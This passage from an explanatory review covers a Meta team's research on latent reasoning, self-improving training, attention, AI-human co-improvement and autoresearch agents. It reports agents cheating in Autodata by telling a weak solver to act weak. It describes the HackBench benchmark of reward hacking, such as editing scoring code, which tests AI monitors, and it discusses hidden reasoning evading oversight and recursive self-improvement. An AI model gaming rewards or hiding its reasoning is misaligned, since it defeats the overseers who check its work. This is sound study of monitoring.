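ProntoQA and ProsQA are artificial logic tests. In ProsQA, the model has to find a path through a web of facts about made-up concepts, with many dead ends. A model that writes its steps commits to one path early and sometimes invents a fact to escape a dead end, such as the rule "every yumpus is a rempus" in one puzzle. Hao and colleagues argue that a hidden state can represent several possible paths at once. In one example, they made the model switch back to words after one hidden step, and its top choice had a probability of only 0.33. After two hidden steps, it gave a probability of 0.87 to a concept on a different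 branch.

Their control experiments weaken this explanation. On ProsQA, where Coconut beat written reasoning, a version with the same gradual schedule but no hidden steps scored 95.5%, almost as much as Coconut, so most of the gain came from the schedule. The hidden steps did matter on GSM8K, since the version without them scored only 21.6%, but written reasoning still scored well above Coconut.

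The drawback is that people can no longer read the reasoning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this could hide. A small Qwen model was given a problem with a missing number: a typhoon killed nine of Haley's trees, so how many more trees died than survived? The model wrote in its chain of thought that the total was missing, then that the problem must be solvable, and answered 9. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell that the model had detected the missing total.

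Researchers can recover some of what happens in hidden steps. Hao and colleagues translated one hidden state from a mathematics problem into words and found intermediate values of the calculation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies cause and effect between hidden steps, using versions of Coconut built on models of up to 4 billion parameters. These are laboratory studies of small models, and their methods are far slower than reading written reasoning.

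A model could also report on itself afterwards. Tan and colleagues cite 2025 work by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession of where it had failed to comply, and rewarded the confession separately for honesty. But if the reasoning were hidden, nobody could check the confession against it. Written reasoning is an imperfect record too, because a model may not reach its answer by the steps it writes down. Even so, the gains Coconut has shown so far do not justify giving it up.

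### Starting earlier in training

In most of the team's recent work, models reason in words. In a paper first released in January 2026 and later expanded, Tan and colleagues, including Weston, Sukhbaatar and Li, argue that developers leave safety, factuality and reasoning until post-training, when a model's patterns of behavior have already formed. They propose using a finished model as a teacher during the earlier stages of training.

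In their version of pretraining, the student reads the start of a document and writes the next 128 tokens, usually sixteen times. The teacher can also rewrite the original continuation, for example to steer an unsafe passage toward safe content. A judge scores the candidates, and the student trains with DPO on the best and worst. Early in training, the original text or a rewrite usually scores highest, but the student's own attempts do so more often later.

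Tan and colleagues mainly tested this by continuing to train a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. In separate runs, its average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6 (a relative gain of 36.2%) and its safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1 (18.5%). Neither run used the teacher's rewrites. The gains came from judging the student's attempts and, in the safety run, the original text as well. Adding rewrites to the safety run lowered its score to 88.9.

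The factuality result needs some caution because GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the student during training and also marked most of the factuality tests. Gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, where scores rose from 22.4 to 27.7 on one measure and from 35.9 to 42.5 on another. The safety result is somewhat more independent, since a smaller Llama model was the judge in training and GPT-OSS-120B marked only the tests. However, a safety score can mislead on its own, because a student trained on its own text without a judge scored 99.5 for safety by writing harmless gibberish.

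Rewrites were more useful when Tan and colleagues trained the same model from scratch. The safety score was 85.2 after ordinary pretraining and 96.7 after pretraining on rewrites. Having a judge choose between rewrites and the student's own text raised the score only to 97.5, but greatly improved the writing. GPT-OSS-120B preferred the resulting model's text to the original Llama's in 32.4% of comparisons, compared with 1.3% for the model given ordinary pretraining.

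Tan and colleagues added a mid-training stage, between pretraining and post-training, that teaches a model to think while it reads. A teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, inserted short thoughts into web pages and mathematical text, and a student model, Llama-3-8B, learned to imitate them. The student then read part of a passage, wrote its own thought and continued the text. It received a reward if the teacher judged the continuation close enough to the original. Finally, the researchers gave every version of the student the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers.

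| Training before the final stage | Average on five reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 16.5% |
| Text with the teacher's thoughts | 34.8% |
| The same, plus practice with rewards | 38.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a much larger model, and reinforcement learning added 3.6 points. The method helped a stronger student model far less. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 90.7% on GSM8K before this training, well above the 81.6% that Pang and colleagues reached with a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. Imitating the teacher's thoughts cut its score to 63.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.1%. Of the five tests, only GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, improved clearly, from 38.8% to 42.5%.

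The third method, **post-thinking**, has the model assess its answer after giving it. The model writes a short critique and a verdict, such as "safe" or "incorrect". It first learns to do this by imitating a teacher's critiques. In mathematics, it can then continue training without the teacher, because an answer key shows whether each verdict was right.

On the safety tests, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 94.6 with this training, compared with 91.1 for the pretraining method alone. It scored 98.2 when it wrote eight answers and used its own verdicts to choose one, and 99.4 when GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 86 times larger, chose instead. Tan and colleagues had to balance the safe and unsafe training examples carefully. Otherwise, as the smaller model's answers became safer, nearly all its training verdicts became "safe", and it stopped telling safe answers from unsafe ones.

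For mathematics, Tan and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way with one that had only ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point. The post-thinking model averaged 52.3% accuracy on MATH-500, and the other model averaged 47.7%. Extra training may explain part of the difference, since the post-thinking model went through three further stages and the other model through one. A comparison within the post-thinking model better isolates the value of its verdicts. A simple vote among eight of its answers was right 63.1% of the time, and giving more weight to answers the model had judged correct raised this to 65.3%.

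The model did not judge solutions reliably outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, its verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, about the same as chance. It tended to guess an option itself and mark the solution wrong if the two differed. Even in mathematics, it sometimes reworked the problem, repeated the solution's mistake, and approved the answer. It did better when it substituted the answer back into the original equation.

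Tan and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

1 − (c − r)²

where r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.19, and one given with 0.3 earns 0.91. If the model's answers to some kind of problem are right 70% of the time, it earns most on average by stating 0.7, so bluffing does not pay. When Tan and colleagues discarded answers with a confidence below 0.5, 82.8% of the rest were right, compared with 78.6% for a model trained only to solve problems. On the problem about Haley's trees, the model still answered 9 but gave that answer a confidence of 0.1.

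"Self-improving" describes the long-term plan better than these experiments. Under that plan, each generation of models will help train the next, but Tan and colleagues did not run a second generation. Their main teacher came from another company and was far larger than its students, none of which had more than 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that their form of pretraining is slower than the ordinary kind, but they expect it to become worthwhile as computing power grows and new text becomes scarce. Experiments of this size cannot test that expectation.

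### Memory as attention

The team's 2024 and 2025 memory papers change attention, the mechanism a language model uses to find relevant parts of its text. For each token, the model computes a query (what to look for), a key (what queries are matched against) and a value (the information to pass on). It compares the current query with every earlier key and gives the most weight to the values whose keys match best.

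Attention also needs to know where each token stands, and models usually count tokens to find out. This makes it hard to look up "the previous sentence", because sentences vary in length. Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, let the model decide what to count. For the current token i and an earlier token j, the position is

p(i, j) = g(i, j) + g(i, j+1) + … + g(i, i), where g(i, m) = σ(query of i · key of m)

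Each g is a gate between 0 (ignore this token) and 1 (count it). If every gate is 1, the model counts tokens as usual. If only the gates at full stops are 1, it counts sentences. Positions can be fractions, so the model blends the learned codes for the two nearest whole numbers. For example, the code for position 2.3 is 70% of the code for 2 and 30% of the code for 3.

In the Flip-Flop test, a model gets a string of instructions to write, ignore or read a single bit, and must recall the last bit written. When Golovneva and colleagues used more distracting instructions than the model had seen in training, a model with their position encoding method made errors 4.9% of the time, compared with 20.3% for one with RoPE, a widely used way of encoding position. The benefit on ordinary text was much smaller. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 23.46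 with their method and 23.81 with ordinary relative positions. The models in these tests had at most about 124 million parameters.

A year later, the same four researchers changed a different part of attention in *Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In standard attention, each weight depends on one query and one key, so a search for a sentence that mentions both Alice and a rabbit has to represent both words in a single query. The new method replaces each score with a learned weighted sum of the scores around it, so nearby matches for "Alice" and "rabbit" can reinforce each other. It also mixes the results of attention heads, which are separate searches that run in parallel.

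The team first tested small models on finding the block of random letters that contained two given letters. With blocks of five letters, the standard model got 51.6% wrong on average and the new model 0.1%, though the standard model's results varied enormously between runs. The team then pretrained models with 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens. The new design lowered average perplexity from 11.25 to 11.09 and raised the average score on nine common benchmarks from 43.7% to 44.4%.

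The difference was much larger when the models had to retrieve six facts hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. The standard model found 31.9%, and Multi-Token Attention found 67.0%. A rival design, the Differential Transformer, achieved much of the same gain, finding 60.0%. Multi-Token Attention's score rose to 79.0% without a normalisation step that had helped it predict ordinary text.

The team now seems to work less on memory than on reasoning and alignment. Meta's April 2026 job advertisement still lists new memory techniques, but *Autodata* and Tan and colleagues' paper are both about training data, judging and reasoning. The team's work on memory has also narrowed. BlenderBot 3 kept facts about its users from one conversation to the next, while the methods in these two papers help a model search text it has already been given. Cost may be one reason for the shift, because testing a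 new form of attention usually means pretraining a model from scratch, whereas the team can test a new way of judging answers on a model that anyone can download.

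## Why does the team now favour people and AI improving together?

By late 2025 the team had built models that wrote their own tasks, rewarded their own answers and helped to train their own judges. In December Weston and Foerster proposed co-improvement, in which people and AI do AI research together and each gets better through the work. They argued that the field should pursue this rather than continue towards AI that improves itself without people. Their position paper presents arguments but no experiments.

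They classify self-improvement by what a system may change about itself:

| Kind of self-improvement | Weights | Training data | Objective | Architecture | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Training on its own output | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Setting its own tasks | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Judging its own answers | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Rewriting its algorithm or architecture | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
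| Recursive self-improvement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Most of the team's methods, including self-rewarding, go no further than having models judge their own answers. Weston and Foerster list unsolved problems for every kind of self-improvement, including reward hacking, unreliable judging, and the risk that a model sets itself faulty or repetitive tasks. They describe recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a more capable successor, as still theoretical.

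### Faster and safer?

Weston and Foerster base their claim about speed on the history of the field, where the big advances paired new data with a new method. Researchers combined ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs, with the AlexNet neural network, and text from the web with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Each advance took people a lot of work and many dead ends. An AI built to help with that work should shorten the search, especially while people and AI are good at different things. Coding assistants improved because developers made coding a target, and Weston and Foerster want them to target research collaboration too, with its own benchmarks and training data.

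People and AI would work together throughout the research process: choosing problems, building benchmarks, devising methods, designing and running experiments, and analysing errors. They would also collaborate on safety methods, the values a model should follow, computing infrastructure, products and scientific papers. AI could also help large groups of people debate a problem and reach agreement.

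Weston and Foerster argue that working together is safer because people who take part at every step have more chances to notice when something goes wrong. A system left alone to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs. They also expect more capable AI to help fix its own weaknesses. They attribute jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, to the model's failure to understand what is happening to it. They suggest that an AI with superhuman skill in machine-learning theory might make provably safe systems possible, but do not say how.

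Weston and Foerster still expect the end result to be a superintelligence that can improve itself. They use "co-superintelligence" to mean the gain in people's own knowledge and abilities along the way. They also want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. The weakest part of their case is that they don't explain what would keep people necessary once a system can improve without them. Their claim about speed is similarly limited, because it depends on AI not yet being able to do research alone, which they expect to change.

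They favour "managed openness", by which they mean that researchers should normally publish work others can reproduce and withhold only what they must to prevent harm. They note that several companies have become more secretive, and warn against citing the fear of misuse when the real motive is commercial rivalry. They leave open who should decide what is too dangerous to publish.

In 2024 Foerster co-wrote *The AI Scientist*, about a system that automates research from the first idea to the finished paper. Weston and Foerster now argue against such systems, which they contrast with their own goal of better research rather than more papers.

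### Autodata

The team's most automated data work came after this argument. In the July 2026 version of *Autodata*, Meta's researchers had one AI agent direct four other models. A challenger reads a computer science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a scoring rubric. A weak solver with 4 billion parameters and a strong solver with 397 billion each try the question three times. A judge scores their answers from 0 to 1.

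The agent accepts a question only if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the difference is at least 0.2. For example, scores of 0.67 and 0.49 would fail because the gap is only 0.18, and the challenger would then try a different angle. Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average, and most rejected questions were too easy for the weak solver.

When the challenger wrote questions without this loop, the weak solver scored 0.677 and the strong one 0.696, a gap of 0.019. With the loop, they scored 0.458 and 0.772, a gap of 0.314. Much of this increase follows from the rule, which throws out questions with a small gap, so the results of training on the questions matter more than the gap.

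The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model on about 1,300 questions of each kind. On held-out questions from the loop, its score rose from 0.366 to 0.500 after training on ordinary questions and to 0.632 after training on the loop's questions. On held-out ordinary questions, it rose from 0.630 to 0.727 after training on ordinary questions and to 0.774 after training on the loop's. However, the same model, Kimi-K2.6, wrote the questions, supplied the training rewards and graded the answers in these tests.

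An experiment on legal reasoning gives more independent evidence, because it used an outside benchmark, PRBench-Legal, with GPT-5 as one of the markers. GPT-5 gave the small model 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on ordinary questions and 0.441 after training on the loop's questions. It gave the 397-billion-parameter model 0.404. In this case the loop made questions *easier*, because the weak solver had often scored zero on every attempt, and GRPO can't learn from attempts that all score the same. On an outside test of mathematics and physics, training on the loop's questions led to 51.5% accuracy, barely above the 51.1% from ordinary ones.

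The researchers then had AI agents rewrite the data-making agent's instructions. Over 233 rounds, the share of that agent's questions that separated the two solvers rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. This moved the team closer to a system that rewrites its own code.

Some agents cheated, for instance by telling the weak solver to act weak, so the researchers tightened the restrictions. They also found questions that tested particular numbers in a paper instead of general reasoning. They concluded that removing people completely was unlikely to be desirable, since training data so strongly affects a model's abilities and how safely it behaves. They named research shared between people and agents as a main direction for future work.

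### Does human direction help?

In October, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took up that direction in *Aligning Autoresearch* with four projects on autoresearch agents, which attempt AI research tasks from start to finish. Weston is a co-author, and the first author is Tianjian Li, not the Xian Li who led the work on instruction backtranslation.

In AutoBenchmark, an agent running on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 builds a benchmark for other research agents. It writes ten tasks, sees how two models perform on them, and revises the tasks over ten rounds. The agent could easily lower the scores by making the tasks impossible, so AI judges also check that each version is valid, correct, feasible and useful. The agent builds on the hardest version that has passed.

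Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave at the start. Brief direction was one sentence about what to test. Detailed direction was a full specification with a selection of source material. They then gave each finished benchmark to Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in making it:

| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score (lower means harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | none | 98.0 |
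| Graveyard Bench: avoiding research ideas already known to fail | brief | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | detailed | 84.4 |
| Rebuttal Bench: judging whether a reply answers a reviewer's criticism | brief | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | detailed | 65.9 |

The gap between 98.0 and 65.9 cannot all be credited to human direction, because the only run without direction also had a different subject. Each benchmark has ten tasks worth ten points each, so the two versions of Graveyard Bench differ by less than one task's worth of points. The two versions of Rebuttal Bench make a fairer comparison, and the one with detailed direction scored 17.2 points lower. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the source material.

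A third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, tests whether agents can repair faults that make a model train badly without causing an error message. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two copies and gave one of them three instructions from a person, such as to set jobs that take several hours. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best benchmark from the copy with the instructions and 88.1 on the best from the other. An Nvidia model that had no influence on the process scored 48.8 and 83.8. The advice clearly helped make the benchmark harder, although this was a single trial and Muse Spark also judged the quality of the benchmarks. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

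### Catching agents that cheat

Human oversight is of little use if nobody notices when an agent cheats. HackBench tests whether AI monitors can find reward hacking in records of research agents at work. An agent might add the test questions to its training data, for example, or edit the scoring code to keep only its best run. The benchmark has 169 records. The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but the agent cheats in only one command.

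Agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so Li and colleagues found only 41 natural cases. For the other 128, they had a model insert cheating commands into real records and adjust the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where those two disagreed.

A monitor has to name the exact commands. Precision is the share of flagged commands that really are cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

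F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a record has one cheating command and a monitor flags that command and one innocent one, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1, at 64.9%, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder at 61.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.0%, and the lowest score was 32.3%.

These results show that AI monitors miss many cheats. Li and colleagues did not test people as monitors, so it is unclear whether people would catch more, and few people could closely read a million characters for every experiment. Every record in HackBench contains cheating, so the scores do not measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent. Li and colleagues released the records, so others can use them to test better monitors.

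### Training models to work with people

AutoInteract prepares models for users who explain themselves badly or change their minds. It turns a coding problem with known tests into a conversation in which a simulated user gradually reveals the requirements, reports faults or asks for changes. Li and colleagues based these users on records of real people working with coding agents. They kept a conversation only if the model they wanted to train passed at most 40% of the checks on average and a stronger model passed at least 70%. They then used the original tests to determine the reward.

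| Test | Model size | Before | Trained on ordinary problems | AutoInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems given over several turns | 4 billion | 23.0% | 36.7% | 43.2% |
| Competition problems given over several turns | 27 billion | 37.2% | 38.0% | 50.6% |
| SWE-Together (work on software projects) | 4 billion | 6.0% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Together | 27 billion | 34.9% | 27.1% | 38.5% |

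Conversation itself made a difference. When Li and colleagues put the same kind of problem into a single message, the smaller model's score on the multi-turn competition problems fell from 43.2% to 29.2%. But by one measure, the trained models became harder to work with. On SWE-Together, an index of how much the user had to correct the model rose from 3.78 to 6.58 for the smaller model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the larger one. The users in these tests were simulated too, and the work was programming, which is only part of research.

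The fourth project is about clear writing. Li and colleagues removed a section from published papers, had a model write a replacement, and asked AI judges which version was better. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writing model and the judge. When the judges used rubrics generated by GPT-5.6, they always preferred the model's version. If the published sections are better, a model trained on these judgements would learn to write worse.

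Li and colleagues' remedy, RL-XAR, assumes that expert writing should score higher than a model's. One model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score the experts' writing above that of the model being trained. They then use those rubrics as the reward for GRPO, and can look for new ones that still distinguish the trained model's writing from the experts'. The resulting rubrics favour selecting material and writing concisely over cramming the whole paper into each section.

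On a scale where the human text scores 10, training raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 8.1 to 9.6 on paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 on stories. On Wikipedia articles its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The paper scores are partly circular because the model had trained on two of the three sets of rubrics. In small blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the original's by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 for stories.

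Training also distorted the style of the stories. The average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. A second reward based on countable features then brought it down to 20. Li and colleagues did not test whether better writing helps people understand an agent's research or spot its mistakes, which co-improvement would require.

### Will people stay involved?

The most direct rival to this view is the idea that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for this in an essay on the "era of experience", and expect AI to design and run experiments autonomously. They admit that this gives people fewer chances to intervene, and Weston and Foerster quote that admission to argue against the approach.

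Some researchers also dispute the claim that co-improvement is faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully autonomous self-improvement could bring the most dramatic gains, possibly faster than exponential growth, although its dynamics are poorly understood and physical work such as making chips would slow it down. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) gives an economic reason for automation: when people do the research, progress takes more and more human effort as the problems get harder. In support of co-improvement, *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, notes that self-improving agents tend to get better for a while and then stall, at a level that depends partly on how well they measure improvement. AutoBenchmark suggests that people can still help with that measurement.

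Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to Weston and Foerster within days in *Import AI 437* (Clark, 2025). He called their goal sensible but hard to achieve, and wondered whether they were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist". They do not seem to have replied directly.

Some of the best evidence on Clark's question now comes from Anthropic. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew on about 15,000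 tasks, but Claude itself rated how much of the work AI did.

Co-improvement fits these figures, which show people and AI sharing nearly all the work, but the trend is less favourable to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is one of the tasks that Weston and Foerster want people to share with AI.

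It is less clear how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), in a note for the AI evaluation group METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the estimate. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both estimates concern people working with AI, so they support the view that collaboration speeds up research, but they cannot show whether it is faster than full autonomy.

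People can also take part in the process without having much control over it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a simple program, people may find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its successor. The process could also become too fast or too complicated to follow, even if the AI tried to help. Conitzer was not writing about Weston and Foerster, but the objection applies to them because they rely on people to guide each step. Scale is also a problem. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

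Competition could also push people out. Conitzer models two parties that must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a party a benefit of 1, but each start causes expected damage to both parties, for example 0.75. If neither starts, both get 0. If only one starts, it gets 0.25 and the other gets −0.75. If both start, both get −0.5. Each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start they end up worse off than if neither had. Weston and Foerster avoid this dilemma by claiming that the safer route is also the faster one. If full autonomy turns out to be faster, a laboratory that keeps people involved will have to accept falling behind or persuade its rivals to slow down too.
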